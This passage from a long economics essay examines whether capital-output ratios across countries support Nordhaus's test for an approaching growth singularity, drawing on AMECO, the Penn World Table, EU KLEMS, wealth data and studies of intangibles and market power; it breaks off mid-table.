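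AMECO's figures show Canada's ratio of capital to output rising 48% between 2000 and 2019, which is too large to believe. In the OECD figures in DBnomics' *NAAG Chapter 8*, Canada's real capital stock grew 69% over the same period. Both can be right only if Canada's output grew 14% in those 19 years. If output grew a more realistic 2% a year, the OECD stock rose about 16% relative to output.

AMECO also starts most of its long series in 1960 at a ratio of exactly 3, which is evidently an assumption. An error in the starting stock fades as old assets wear out and output grows. With 5% depreciation and 3% growth, a starting ratio that is too high by 1 is still too high by 0.2 after 20 years and by 0.04 after 40. The assumption hardly affects recent figures for these countries, but it could explain much of an apparent fall in the 1960s and 1970s.

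The Penn World Table covers far more countries. The version the University of Groningen released in October 2025 has data on 185 countries up to 2023. The IMF has its own capital stock dataset, but builds it from OECD figures and an older version of the Penn World Table, so it isn't an independent check.

China's real capital-output ratio rose from 4.9 in 2019 to 5.5 in 2023, or nearly 3% a year, as the capital stock grew 35% and output grew 20%. The ratio is the Penn World Table series in *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China* divided by the one in *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*, both published on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

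Under Nordhaus's test, a rise that fast would be a point in favour of a singularity, but heavy investment combined with slowing growth would be a more ordinary explanation. By the steady-state formula, an economy that invests 45% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year settles at a capital-output ratio of 3.2 if it grows 9% a year, and at 5.0 if it grows 4%. If a country keeps investing heavily as its growth slows, its ratio will therefore rise, and can keep rising for a long time. Hoffman's *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?* cites a study by McQuinn and Whelan in which the gap between a country's actual and steady-state ratios closed by about 7% a year, so half the adjustment would take about ten years.

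India's ratio has probably risen too. According to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for India*, the real stock grew 27% between 2019 and 2023. The ratio rose unless output grew at least 6.1% a year over that period, which included the pandemic.

### Capital services in Europe and Japan

For France, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, the trend has to come from studies of why productivity growth slowed, which measure capital services instead of stocks. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2025) covers the United States and five European countries. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022), an Oxford-led review, covers the United States, Japan and three European countries.

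Neither study reports the growth of the capital-output ratio, but their results imply it. In the table, capital is assumed to receive a third of income.

| Country | Implied yearly change in the services-output ratio, Fernald and colleagues, 2007–2019 | Implied yearly change, Goldin and colleagues, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| France | +0.8% | −0.4% |
| Germany | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Italy | +0.4% (to 2018) | Not covered |
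| Japan | Not covered | −0.1% (to 2015) |
| United Kingdom | −0.2% | +0.1% |

Estimates for France, Germany and the United Kingdom differ on whether capital rose or fell relative to output, partly because they cover different parts of the economy. Fernald and colleagues look only at the market economy, leaving out government, education, health and real estate, while Goldin and colleagues include real estate. Coverage may also explain why Fernald and colleagues' US figures imply that capital rose relative to output by about 0.9% a year (assuming a capital share of 40%), compared with 0.2% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for private business.

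The two teams also used different editions of the same European database, EU KLEMS, and revisions between editions can be large. The 2023 working paper by Fernald and colleagues compares editions for 1995–2007. Subtracting output growth from capital growth in each one gives the trend in the ratio:

| Country | 2009 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +2.0% a year | +0.1% a year |
| France | +0.6% | −0.5% |
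| United Kingdom | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| United States | +1.1% | +0.8% |

Both columns cover the same years, but France's ratio rises in the 2009 edition and falls in the 2021 edition. Britain's statistical office gives a third estimate for the United Kingdom, a fall of 0.4% a year. Most of the change between editions comes from the capital figures, because the compilers changed how they estimate them. A trend of half a percentage point a year in either direction is therefore within measurement error for these countries.

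The German evidence leans towards a fall in the capital-output ratio. It includes the AMECO stock figures, Goldin and colleagues' results and the OECD's productivity accounts. In CEIC's *Germany Investment in Capital Stocks and Services*, which reproduces the OECD figures, the ratio's median contribution to German productivity growth was −0.12 percentage points a year in 1985–2022. The contribution was +2.3 points in the recession year of 2009 and −1.3 points in 2010.

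### Slower capital deepening without a falling ratio

The slowdown in capital deepening is much better established than any trend in the capital-output ratio. Goldin and colleagues calculate how much the growth of capital per hour added to the growth of output per hour before and after 2005, in percentage points a year:

| Country | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.09 | 0.38 |
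| Japan | 1.07 | 0.26 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Germany | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| France | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Capital's contribution shrank everywhere, but growth in output per hour slowed as well. In Japan after 2005, capital per hour and output per hour both grew about 0.8% a year, which left the ratio of capital to output almost unchanged. According to OECD figures in CEIC's *Japan GDP*, growth in the country's productive capital stock fell from 4.9% in 1990 to a forecast 0.2% for 2025. Even with growth that slow, the ratio need not fall if output grows just as slowly.

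Spain is an exception to the slowdown. In Fernald and colleagues' data, the contribution of capital per hour there rose from 0.2 percentage points a year before 2007 to 0.9 afterward.

### Two formulas for the same slowdown

Goldin and colleagues attribute 44% of the US productivity slowdown and 57% of Germany's to weaker growth in capital per hour. Fernald and colleagues conclude that capital had no important independent role and that slower growth in efficiency (total factor productivity, or TFP) more than explains the slowdown. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of formula.

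Goldin and colleagues use the standard one. If α is capital's share of income and the quality of the workforce doesn't change,

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth

Fernald and colleagues prefer a version with the capital-output ratio:

growth of output per hour = α/(1 − α) × growth of the capital-output ratio + TFP growth ÷ (1 − α)

Both rearrange the same identity, but they attribute growth differently. Suppose capital's share is one third, capital always grows as fast as output, and TFP growth drops from 1.2% to 0.4% a year. Growth in output per hour then drops from 1.8% to 0.6%. Growth in capital per hour drops by the same amount, because an economy that grows more slowly needs less new equipment.

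In the capital-per-hour formula, capital's contribution falls from 0.6 points before the slowdown to 0.2 after it, so the formula attributes a third of the slowdown to capital. The capital-output formula attributes all of it to TFP, because capital contributes nothing before or after. Investment slowed in this example only because TFP did.

The working paper by Fernald and colleagues reports results from both formulas, so the formula's effect can be separated from that of the data. The table shows the share of the slowdown attributed to capital under each calculation. The last two columns come from rounded figures, so they are accurate only to within several points.

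| Country | Capital per hour, Goldin and colleagues | Capital per hour, Fernald and colleagues | Capital-output ratio, Fernald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 35% | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 30% | −10% |
| France | 7% | 5% | −30% |
| Germany | 57% | 35% | 10% |

With the same formula, the two teams almost agree on three of the four countries, despite using different data and periods. Changing the formula makes capital's share of the slowdown negative in those three, which means that the ratio softened the slowdown by contributing more to growth after 2007 than before. A sizeable disagreement about the data remains only for Germany.

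Using EU KLEMS data, Goldin and colleagues attribute 98% of Japan's slowdown to capital per hour. Converting their figures to the capital-output formula gives about the same answer, because TFP growth didn't slow in those data. Japan's capital-output ratio rose about 1.5% a year before 2005 and then stopped rising. With OECD data, however, they find that TFP explains almost 30% of the slowdown.

Fernald and Inklaar, in *The UK Productivity Puzzle in an International Comparative Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to Britain, where weak investment is a popular explanation for poor productivity. They find that productivity growth slowed in much the same way in the United States and northern Europe, mainly because TFP growth slowed. Britain's productivity fell only about four percentage points relative to the United States after 2007, mostly because of its mix of industries and problems in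 mining.

The capital-output formula treats slow TFP growth as the cause of slow investment, but causation may also run the other way, for instance if new techniques come built into new equipment. Goldin and colleagues suspect that slower growth in intangible capital reduced TFP growth in a similar way. The formula would then attribute to TFP a slowdown that began with investment. This matters for economic policy but not for Nordhaus's test, which depends only on whether capital grew faster or slower than output.

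### Why wealth has outgrown income

In 2014 Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman published a history of national wealth in eight rich countries. They found that wealth had risen from two or three years of national income in 1970 to between four and six years in 2010. Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues (2025), in *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025*, a study that Piketty co-wrote, extend this work to the whole world. They divide the market value of all assets by net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation:

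| World wealth, % of net domestic product | 1980 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including the land under it | 148 | 291 |
| Business and other assets | 243 | 336 |
| Total | 391 | 627 |

The wealth-income ratio therefore rose by 60% in 45 years, while the current-cost ratio of US private produced assets to GDP was slightly lower in 2024 than in 1980. The two can diverge because wealth includes things that nobody produced. A hypothetical economy shows how:

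| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100 | 130 |
| Buildings, machines and software | 300 | 364 |
| Land | 100 | 260 |
| Value of company shares above the cost of companies' assets | 0 | 65 |
| Total wealth | 400 | 689 |
| Produced capital ÷ output | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Wealth ÷ output | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Measured as wealth, capital here rose by a third relative to output, while produced capital fell by 7%. The OECD warns against using balance-sheet measures of capital in productivity research.

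Land is a large part of the difference. Hoffman cites an estimate by Davis and Palumbo that land makes up about half the value of American homes, up from 32% in 1984. If the value of the buildings kept pace with income, that change would raise housing wealth by 36% relative to income. The Penn World Table and other perpetual-inventory estimates exclude land, because buying a plot from its previous owner isn't investment in a new asset.

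Housing accounts for about 60% of the rise in world wealth relative to output since 1980, and for much of the rise in capital's share of income. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that the long-run increase in capital's share since 1948, after depreciation, came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's share fell until the 1970s and later rose by roughly as much. He argued that limits on land and building made housing scarce and existing homes more valuable, whereas Piketty had emphasised the accumulation of capital.

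Wealth also rises with share prices, even if companies own the same factories and software as before, because Bauluz and colleagues value companies by what investors pay for them. A higher price may reflect valuable assets that the accounts miss, or it may reflect market power. The researchers prefer market values but also publish book values, which are companies' assets minus their debts.

Measuring capital against net output instead of GDP also has a small effect. In Austria, depreciation rose from 16.7% of GDP in 1980 to 21.0% in 2023, according to OECD figures. This would have raised the ratio of capital to net output by 5% even if the ratio of capital to GDP hadn't changed.

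### How much of the wealth is new capital

Bauluz and colleagues attribute about half of the rise in the world wealth-income ratio to price gains and the other half to saving. Without price gains, wealth would have risen from 391% of net output to roughly 510%.

That half matters because, for the world as a whole, saving has to pay for new assets. A household that saves to buy land only moves money to the seller, and one country's claims on another cancel out. Produced capital therefore seems to have grown faster than output worldwide, especially in East Asia. Total capital there rose from 480% of net output in 1980 to 832% in 2025, driven first by Japan and then by China. The region also had large price gains, especially in Japan around 1990, but Bauluz and colleagues attribute the wide gap between its ratio and those of other regions mainly to its unusually high saving.

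Wealth has risen while produced capital has stayed flat in the United States, but in China the Penn World Table shows real capital rising steeply too. National balance sheets cover 85–90% of world output in recent years, and for the remaining countries Bauluz and colleagues assume ratios similar to those of comparable neighbours.

### Wealth and the singularity tests

Nordhaus's test would show a slowly rising ratio if it were applied to wealth instead of produced capital. World wealth has risen about 1% a year relative to net output since 1980, compared with about 9% a year for effective capital in the early decades of his simulation. The ratio has also swung widely before. Bauluz and colleagues put the ratio of capital to output at about 400% in 1800, 500% in 1910 and 300% in 1950, and computers caused none of those swings. They attribute the swings largely to politics, institutions and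 the balance of power between owners and workers, although they admit that their data can't properly separate the causes.

The average return on the world's wealth fell from 7.5% in 1980 to 5.6% in 2025, whereas the return on capital rises from the start in Nordhaus's simulation of a singularity. Higher asset prices account for part of this fall, because they reduce the return on each dollar of wealth even if the income from it stays the same.

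Confusing wealth with capital can also distort estimates of the elasticity of substitution. Multiplying the return by the wealth ratio gives capital's share of net income, which rose from about 29% to 35%, an increase of about 20%. The wealth ratio rose 60%. Together, these increases imply an elasticity of about 1.6 under the production function from Nordhaus's simulation, well above the threshold for a singularity.

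The formula requires quantities of capital, but wealth also reflects the prices of land and company shares. In the United States, capital's share of income rose while the real ratio of capital to output fell. If capital's share rose from 35% to 40% while the real ratio fell 10%, the formula would give an elasticity of about 0.4. Neither number is a good estimate, because market power and the direction of technical progress also affect capital's share. But the higher one is largely due to high prices for land and company shares, which don't measure how easily machines can replace workers.

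## Explanations from asset mix, prices and depreciation

Growth has slowed in the United States and most other rich countries, and slower growth should raise the capital-output ratio. If an economy invests 24% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation each year, a drop in growth from 3.5% to 2% raises the steady-state ratio from 2.8 to 3.4. Half of that rise should come within ten years and three quarters within twenty.

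The US current-cost ratio did rise after 2000, but mainly because capital goods became dearer. The real ratio fell. For that to happen while growth slows, a country must invest less of its output, lose its capital faster or pay more for new capital. The table shows what the first two can do:

| Growth | Investment share | Depreciation rate | Steady-state ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 24% | 5% | 2.8 |
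| 2% | 24% | 5% | 3.4 |
| 2% | 24% | 6% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 2.9 |
| 2% | 20% | 6% | 2.5 |

Raising the depreciation rate by one percentage point brings the ratio back to 3, and also reducing investment takes it below its starting level. Prices have a more lasting effect. If capital goods rise in price by 1% a year relative to output, a constant investment share buys less and less capital, and the real ratio eventually falls 1% a year for as long as the price rise continues.

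### Which assets account for the fall

By Nordhaus's figures, equipment made up 15.7% of US private fixed assets in 2012 and intellectual property 6.4%. The other 78% was structures: homes, offices, factories and so on. The growth of the whole stock relative to output is roughly the average for the three groups, weighted by these shares. In 2000–2012 the total fell 0.2% a year relative to output, while equipment rose 0.6% and intellectual property 1.8%:

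−0.2 = (0.157 × 0.6) + (0.064 × 1.8) + (0.779 × growth of structures)

Structures must therefore have fallen about 0.5% a year relative to output, or 0.7% a year using his higher growth rate for intellectual property, which is probably mistaken.

The same method gives approximate figures for earlier periods. In this table, information capital is information-processing equipment plus intellectual property, and ordinary equipment is all other capital except structures.

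| Yearly change relative to output | Structures | Ordinary equipment | Information capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −0.9% | −0.5% | +4.0% |
| 1990–2000 | −1.8% | −1.2% | +3.8% |
| 2000–2012 | −0.5% | −0.4% | +2.6% |

The stock of structures fell about 40% relative to business output over the 52 years, and fell fastest in the 1990s. BBVA Research (2019) also finds a structural shift in net investment in business structures relative to GDP in the early 1990s.

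Structures still made up 79% of private fixed assets in 2024, and their quantity has hardly grown. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real net fixed investment* shows that real depreciation of business structures rose only 5.4% between 2017 and 2024. Because the Bureau applies nearly fixed depreciation rates to each type of building, the real stock of business structures probably grew about as slowly, at less than 0.8% a year. Private business output grew 2.7% a year after 2019.

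The total ratio therefore mostly measures buildings, which weakens it as a test of Nordhaus's model. The model groups buildings with labour, so a shortage of them is not evidence for or against its prediction. Information capital was also only a tenth of the stock in 2012. For the total ratio to rise 9% a year, as effective capital does early in his simulation, information capital would have had to outgrow output by more than 90% a year.

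The last column of the table is a better test. Information capital outgrew output by much less than 9% a year, which is evidence against an approaching singularity. That evidence would be just as strong if a housing boom had raised the total ratio.

### Shorter-lived assets

The US depreciation rates come from a simple rule:

depreciation rate = declining-balance rate ÷ service life

The declining-balance rate describes how much of an asset's value disappears early in its life. Where no better evidence exists, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *BEA depreciation rates* uses 1.65 for equipment and 0.91 for business structures. Dividing these rates by the asset's service life gives its annual depreciation, so a machine that lasts 10 years loses 16.5% of its remaining value each year, and a building that lasts 40 years loses 2.3%.

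These differences are large enough to change the capital-output ratio even if total investment stays the same. The writer Dror Poleg calculates in his *Data Dashboard* that depreciation in 2024 was 24.4% of the stock of business intellectual property, 13.7% of equipment and 2.8% of structures. In an economy growing 2% a year, investing 1% of output every year eventually builds a stock worth 21% of output if the money goes into structures, but only 4% if it goes into intellectual property. Shifting investment worth 4% of output from structures to intellectual property would therefore eventually lower the ratio by almost 0.7. According to Poleg, intellectual property already accounts for 40.5% of business investment but only 15.1% of the business capital stock.

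Dividing the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets* by the value of the private stock gives the average depreciation rate:

| 1960 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

If investment is 24% of output and output grows 3% a year, the rise in the depreciation rate from 4.3% to 5.7% would lower the steady-state capital-output ratio by 16%. The real ratio fell about 24% between 1960 and 2000, so faster depreciation could account for up to two thirds of that fall.

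Faster depreciation explains little of the fall in the capital-output ratio since then, because the average depreciation rate stopped rising. Intellectual property grew from 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1990 to 7.7% in 2024, but business equipment, which also depreciates quickly, shrank from 19% to 13%. Rising building prices also gave structures, which depreciate slowly, more weight in the average.

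This timing is a problem for a popular account of weak American investment. Conversable Economist's *Gross and Net US Investment* (2026), a blog post, reports that net investment by firms fell from around 40% of gross investment in the 1970s to about 25% in the past decade. It gives the shift to short-lived information technology as the likely reason. But slower growth lowers this percentage too. In a steady state,

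net investment ÷ gross investment = growth ÷ (growth + depreciation)

If the capital stock grows 3.5% a year and depreciates at 5%, net investment is 41% of gross investment. Slowing growth to 2% lowers that share to 29%, and then raising depreciation to 6% lowers it to 25%. On these numbers, slower growth accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

Lower gross investment probably matters more after 2000. Conversable Economist's *US Capital Is Depreciating Faster* (2023) puts US gross investment at 20–25% of GDP historically and about 20% in the decade before the post. A drop from 24% to 20% cancels nearly all of the rise in the capital-output ratio that slower growth should have caused, though the post treats the decline as small.

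In Nordhaus's singularity case, information capital makes up a growing share of all capital. Because information capital is short-lived, the average depreciation rate would rise as a singularity approached, so a fall in the capital-output ratio caused by faster depreciation is not evidence against a singularity. A fall caused by a lower investment share is mild evidence against one, because a surge in the productivity of capital should raise returns and give firms a reason to invest more.

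Depreciation rates are uncertain, especially for buildings. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Capital and MFP Measurement to Asset Depreciation Patterns*, a draft paper by the OECD economists Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2022), compares the rates that different countries use. Canada, France and the United Kingdom write off buildings two to three times as fast as the United States, while Italy's rates are closer to US rates. Applying the faster rates to US data would shrink the private capital stock by up to a third, enough to turn a capital-output ratio of 2.4 into 1.6. The growth rate of the stock changes much less, so the ratio's downward trend is more reliable than its level.

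There is even less evidence about software, for which the Bureau set depreciation rates without any studies of how it loses value. If programs or computers now become obsolete sooner than the Bureau assumes, the capital stock has grown more slowly than the official figures show, and the real ratio of capital to output has fallen further.

### Dearer buildings and cheaper equipment

The price of each type of capital relative to output is its current-cost ratio divided by its real ratio. Between 1960 and 2012, relative to output, the value of structures rose about 7% and their quantity fell about 40%, so their price must have risen almost 80%, or about 1.1% a year. Relative to output, the value of business equipment hardly changed and its quantity rose by a third, so its price fell by roughly a quarter. These figures are approximate because the real ratios use business output and the current-cost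 ratios use GDP.

Buildings have continued to get more expensive. Bureau of Economic Analysis data show that the value of business structures rose 36% between 2020 and 2024. Their real depreciation rose only 3%, so nearly all of the increase in value came from higher prices.

Slow productivity growth in construction is an obvious possible explanation. If wages rise equally fast everywhere, an industry's relative price rises about 1% a year when its productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the average. That would account for most of the trend. But stricter building rules, more expensive materials or higher profits could also raise prices, and a price index doesn't show why prices rose.

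If construction is the cause, the fall in the total ratio suggests that automation has not gone far on building sites. Robots that could do most building work should make buildings cheaper, but building prices have risen. One early reader of Nordhaus's paper remarked that big data had made "virtually no inroads into carpentry". Limited automation in construction is evidence against explosive growth having started across the whole economy, but almost no evidence about whether software will soon replace office workers or researchers, who can work in existing buildings.

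Cheaper equipment can't explain the fall in the real ratio, because it lets firms buy more equipment for the same money. But it helps hold down the current-cost ratio, which for business equipment fell from 35% of GDP in 2012 to 32% in 2024. In a singularity, firms would respond to falling computer prices by buying so much more that spending on information capital came to dominate the economy. Since 2000, spending on information-processing equipment has grown more slowly than even spending on other capital, so in this case the falling current-cost ratio counts against a singularity.

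Real purchases of equipment have weakened as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that equipment added 1.1 percentage points to the growth of capital services in private nonfarm business in 2019, but 0.5 points in 2024. The contribution of research and development rose from 0.5 points to 0.7 over the same period.

### Services, offshoring and public investment

A shift towards services lowers the capital-output ratio if service industries need less capital per dollar of output. Suppose goods producers use $4 of capital per dollar of yearly output and service firms use $2.50. If goods are a third of output, the overall ratio is 3. If they shrink to a fifth, it drops to 2.8. This very large shift lowers the ratio by only 7%, whereas the US real ratio fell by a quarter. Some services, such as rented housing and telephone networks, also need a lot of capital.

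Part of the shift to services is a rise in prices. In an earlier study, Nordhaus found that industries with slow productivity growth tended to take a rising share of spending, though the relationship was only marginally significant. If haircuts become more expensive and people have as many as before, services take a larger share of spending but not of real output, and the real ratio of capital to output doesn't change. He also estimates that changes in what consumers buy have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. A shift to services therefore slows growth slightly, but because it is a change in demand, it is irrelevant to his singularity.

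Moving production abroad takes both capital and output out of the country, so it lowers the capital-output ratio only if the departing industries use more capital per dollar of output than the economy as a whole. If an economy with $300 billion of capital and $100 billion of output loses an industry with $40 billion of capital and $10 billion of output, its ratio falls from 3 to about 2.9.

Offshoring can explain only a limited part of the fall in the American ratio. Homes, which are about half of private fixed assets, can't move abroad. Ordinary equipment, which includes most factory machinery, is much more exposed to offshoring, but its decline lowered the total ratio by only about 0.05 percentage points a year in 2000–2012. Including factory buildings would raise that figure somewhat. Any fall caused by offshoring is irrelevant to a singularity, because the machines are still running in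 other countries and a test of world growth would need to count them.

Lower public investment can't directly reduce Nordhaus's ratio, which covers only private capital. Public capital also hasn't fallen steadily relative to GDP. Subtracting private assets from the Bureau of Economic Analysis total gives government capital worth 76% of GDP in 1960, 84% in 1980, 62% in 2000 and 73% in 2024. Lower public investment could still reduce private capital indirectly, since poor roads or ports might discourage companies from building warehouses. But public investment depends on decisions about taxes and budgets, so a fall in the ratio for this reason would not be evidence about whether machines can replace labour.

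### Errors in quality-adjusted prices

If price indexes miss improvements in capital goods, the measured real ratio of capital to output falls faster than the true one. If they miss improvements in consumer goods, they understate real output growth, and the true ratio has fallen further than the measured one.

Mobile phones are an example of the second error. Nordhaus reports that, as of 2016, the official price index made no explicit adjustment for their quality. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost an estimated $20 to make and was about as good as a separate camera costing $100–200. He also cites the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that including mobile phones late biased the price of telecommunications services by about 2 percentage points a year. An error of that size would understate the growth of total consumption by about 0.05 points a year. Correcting for such hidden gains would make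 the real capital-output ratio fall slightly faster, even though people often cite them as a reason to expect faster growth.

Errors in the price of information capital have the opposite effect, but the effect partly cancels out because new capital goods also count as output. Suppose information capital is 10% of the stock, investment in it is 5% of output, and the price index understates improvement by 5 percentage points a year. Measured capital growth is then too low by 0.5 points and measured output growth by 0.25, so the measured ratio falls 0.25 points a year too fast. The index would have to understate improvement by more than 11 points a year to explain the whole decline of just under 0.6% a year in Nordhaus's data. If the equipment were imported, the error would not affect measured domestic output, and an error about half as large would be enough.

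Intangible assets are especially hard to price. A factory can make the same machine for years, but a company writes a program or designs a drug only once, so statisticians have no identical product to compare from one year to the next. Nakamura (2021), in *Deflating Intangible Investment*, questions whether the real value of investment means the same thing for intangibles as for physical goods.

Much smaller errors would matter for buildings, which make up a large part of the capital stock. If new construction is about 7% of output, overstating building inflation by 0.8 percentage points a year would be enough to produce the entire measured fall in the real ratio. An error of that size is quite possible, because new buildings differ from old ones in insulation, wiring, safety and many other ways. Nordhaus's check for mismeasurement would not have found it, because he was looking for missed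 improvements in information technology.

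## Explanations from intangible capital, market power and weak demand

Low investment is one reason the US real ratio of capital to output has kept falling since 2000, even though slower growth should have raised it. Companies had the money to invest more. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017), in *Investmentless Growth*, calculate that US businesses outside finance put 20% of their profits into net investment in 1962–2001, but only 10% in 2002–2015. Businesses may have been building assets that the accounts don't count, facing too little competition to need more capacity, or expecting too few customers.

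### The investment gap

To judge whether investment was too low, Gutiérrez and Philippon use Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors value assets at more than they cost, the company should buy more of them. In the simplest version of the theory,

net investment as a share of capital = (Q − 1) ÷ γ

where γ measures how expensive it is to expand quickly. They estimated the relationship on US data for 1990–2001 and used it to predict later investment. By 2015 actual investment had fallen short by a total of more than 10% of the capital stock. Industry accounts and the records of listed companies both show the weakness starting around 2000.

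Closing the gap would have raised output as well as capital. If capital's share of income is 30%, 10% more capital raises output by about 3%, so the real ratio for these businesses would have been about 7% higher. That is a sizeable effect, but the gap opened too late to explain most of the fall in Nordhaus's real ratio, which was about 24% between 1960 and 2000 and only about 2% in the next 12 years.

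Q can also be high when a company has no reason to invest. Suppose a retailer owns $100 million of shops and $50 million of software and customer data that its accounts leave out, and every asset is worth what it cost. Its market value is $150 million and its measured Q is 1.5, but a new shop would be worth no more than it cost. A company with $100 million of shops and a local monopoly worth $50 million has the same Q, and it also has no reason to expand, because selling more would push down its prices.

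### Intangible capital and weak investment

In *Understanding Weak Capital Investment*, Crouzet and Eberly (2019) tested whether missing intangibles could create the gap. They compared physical investment by listed US companies with Q and cash flow, then checked whether the shortfall was larger where intangibles made up more of the capital.

Within industries, each percentage-point rise in the intangible share was associated with a 0.21-point larger shortfall in physical investment. The share rose about 30 points between the mid-1990s and 2010, which would account for about 6 points, or two thirds, of the shortfall in the yearly investment rate. However, adjusting the data company by company shrank the gap by only about a quarter in consumer industries, high technology and healthcare.

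The company-level figure is probably too low because nobody can observe what an extra dollar of intangibles is worth to a particular company, and the resulting measurement error weakens the estimated link. The industry figure may be too high, because industries that built up intangibles also changed in other ways. Both figures rely mainly on balance sheets, which record few intangibles except those acquired by buying another company. Crouzet and Eberly got similar industry results when they used official data on software and research to correct for this.

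The investment shortfall was largest among some of the most successful businesses. If high-tech and retail companies had kept investing at their 2000 rates, the overall investment rate in 2015 would have been about 20% higher, and most of its decline would not have happened.

Intangibles may also have made these industries more concentrated. A large company can use the same software in a thousand shops at little extra cost, and patents and brands help keep competitors out. Crouzet and Eberly find that companies whose capital includes a higher proportion of intangibles have larger market shares. In consumer industries, the growth of intangibles coincided mainly with higher productivity. In healthcare it coincided with higher markups (prices relative to the cost of producing one more unit), and in high technology with both. Low investment can therefore reflect efficiency, as with an online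 retailer that needs few shops, or market power, as with a drug company protected by patents.

Gutiérrez and Philippon accept that intangibles matter but point out that intangible investment has also been weak relative to Q since about 2000. A switch from buildings to software can't explain weak investment in both.

### Intangible investment across countries

Official accounts include software, research and artistic originals. They treat spending on brands, staff training and better ways of organising a business as a running cost. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, in *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data*, add these missing assets for Europe, Japan and the United States:

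| Intangible investment, % of output | 1995 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| Japan | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| United Kingdom | About 12 (1997) | 14.3 |
| United States | About 12 | 15.7 |

About half of US intangible investment is missing from the official accounts. WIPO (2026), the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that intangible investment in the economies it covers continued to grow between 2020 and 2025, by 5.5% a year, compared with 3.2% for tangible investment.

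A rising share of spending does not mean that the capital stock is growing faster, because much of the spending only replaces short-lived assets. van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, in *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?*, estimate the growth of real capital stocks in the market economy:

| Yearly growth of the real stock | Tangible, 1996–2007 | Tangible, 2011–2019 | Intangible, 1996–2007 | Intangible, 2011–2019 | All capital, 1996–2007 | All capital, 2011–2019 |
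|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine EU countries | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| United States | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Capital growth slowed in all three even with intangibles included, mostly because tangible assets grew more slowly. The small slowdown in US intangibles may not be real. The 3.5% figure for 1996–2007 can't be right, because the same table gives 4.0% for both of the asset groups that make up the total.

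### Whether missing intangibles reverse the falling ratio

Adding missing intangibles raises both parts of the ratio, because the spending becomes investment and therefore part of output. Missing US investment is about 8% of the enlarged GDP, or 8.5% of the official figure. If these assets lose 30% of their value a year and the economy grows 2%, the steady-state formula gives a missing stock worth 0.085 ÷ 0.32, or 27% of official GDP. The current-cost ratio of private assets to GDP in 2024 then changes from 2.40 to

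(2.40 + 0.27) ÷ 1.085 = 2.46

That is a rise of less than 3%, so even if the whole missing stock had appeared since 1960, it would offset only a small part of the 24% fall in Nordhaus's real ratio. With depreciation of 15% a year, the rise would be about 11%, less than half of the fall. Missing intangibles matter more for a ratio that leaves out housing. With depreciation of 30% a year, they raise the 2024 ratio of private non-housing assets to GDP from 1.23 to about 1.38.

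The effect on the recent trend is also small. Bontadini and colleagues use this formula for the effect on output:

true growth − measured growth = missing investment's share of output × (its growth − measured growth)

According to van Ark and colleagues, missing investment was 10.6% of US market-sector output in 2011–2019 and grew 5% a year in real terms. If measured output grew 2.5% a year, including this investment raises output growth by 0.27 percentage points. The stock of missing capital grew 4.1% a year, and their figures imply that including it raises growth of the total capital stock by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The two changes almost cancel, so if the real capital-output ratio is falling, it still falls at nearly the same rate after both are included.

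A different price index could change this result in either direction. In *Intangibles, markups, and the measurement of productivity growth*, Crouzet and Eberly (2021) value missing intangibles with the prices of professional, administrative and management services, which have risen faster than consumer prices. At these prices, the same spending buys less real capital, and including the missing intangibles would make the real ratio fall faster. Bontadini and colleagues instead allow for the steep fall in advertising costs since 2009, which makes investment in brands grow faster.

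Intangibles affect capital services more than the capital stock, because services give extra weight to short-lived assets. In van Ark and colleagues' figures, tangible and intangible capital per hour together contributed 0.8 percentage points of the 1.2% annual growth in US productivity in 2011–2019. If capital receives 40% of income, its services per hour grew 2% a year. Measured by services, capital therefore rose about 0.8% a year relative to output, so there is a slow rise to explain.

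### Market power and pure profits

A company with market power can earn more by producing less and charging more, so it needs less capital. In a standard model with a fixed technology,

current-cost ratio = α ÷ (μ × R)

where α is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more capital, μ is the markup and R is the yearly cost of using a dollar of capital. If α is 0.3, R is 10% and price equals cost, the ratio is 3. Raising prices to 10% above cost (μ = 1.1) lowers the ratio to 2.7. The ratio then stays there, so a continuing fall requires markups that keep rising.

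*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) estimated R for US corporations outside finance between 1984 and 2014. R has the same components as the rental prices behind the capital-services figures. Multiplying R by the capital stock gives the cost of using capital. What remains after wages, capital costs and production taxes is pure profit.

| Fitted trend | 1984 | 2014 |
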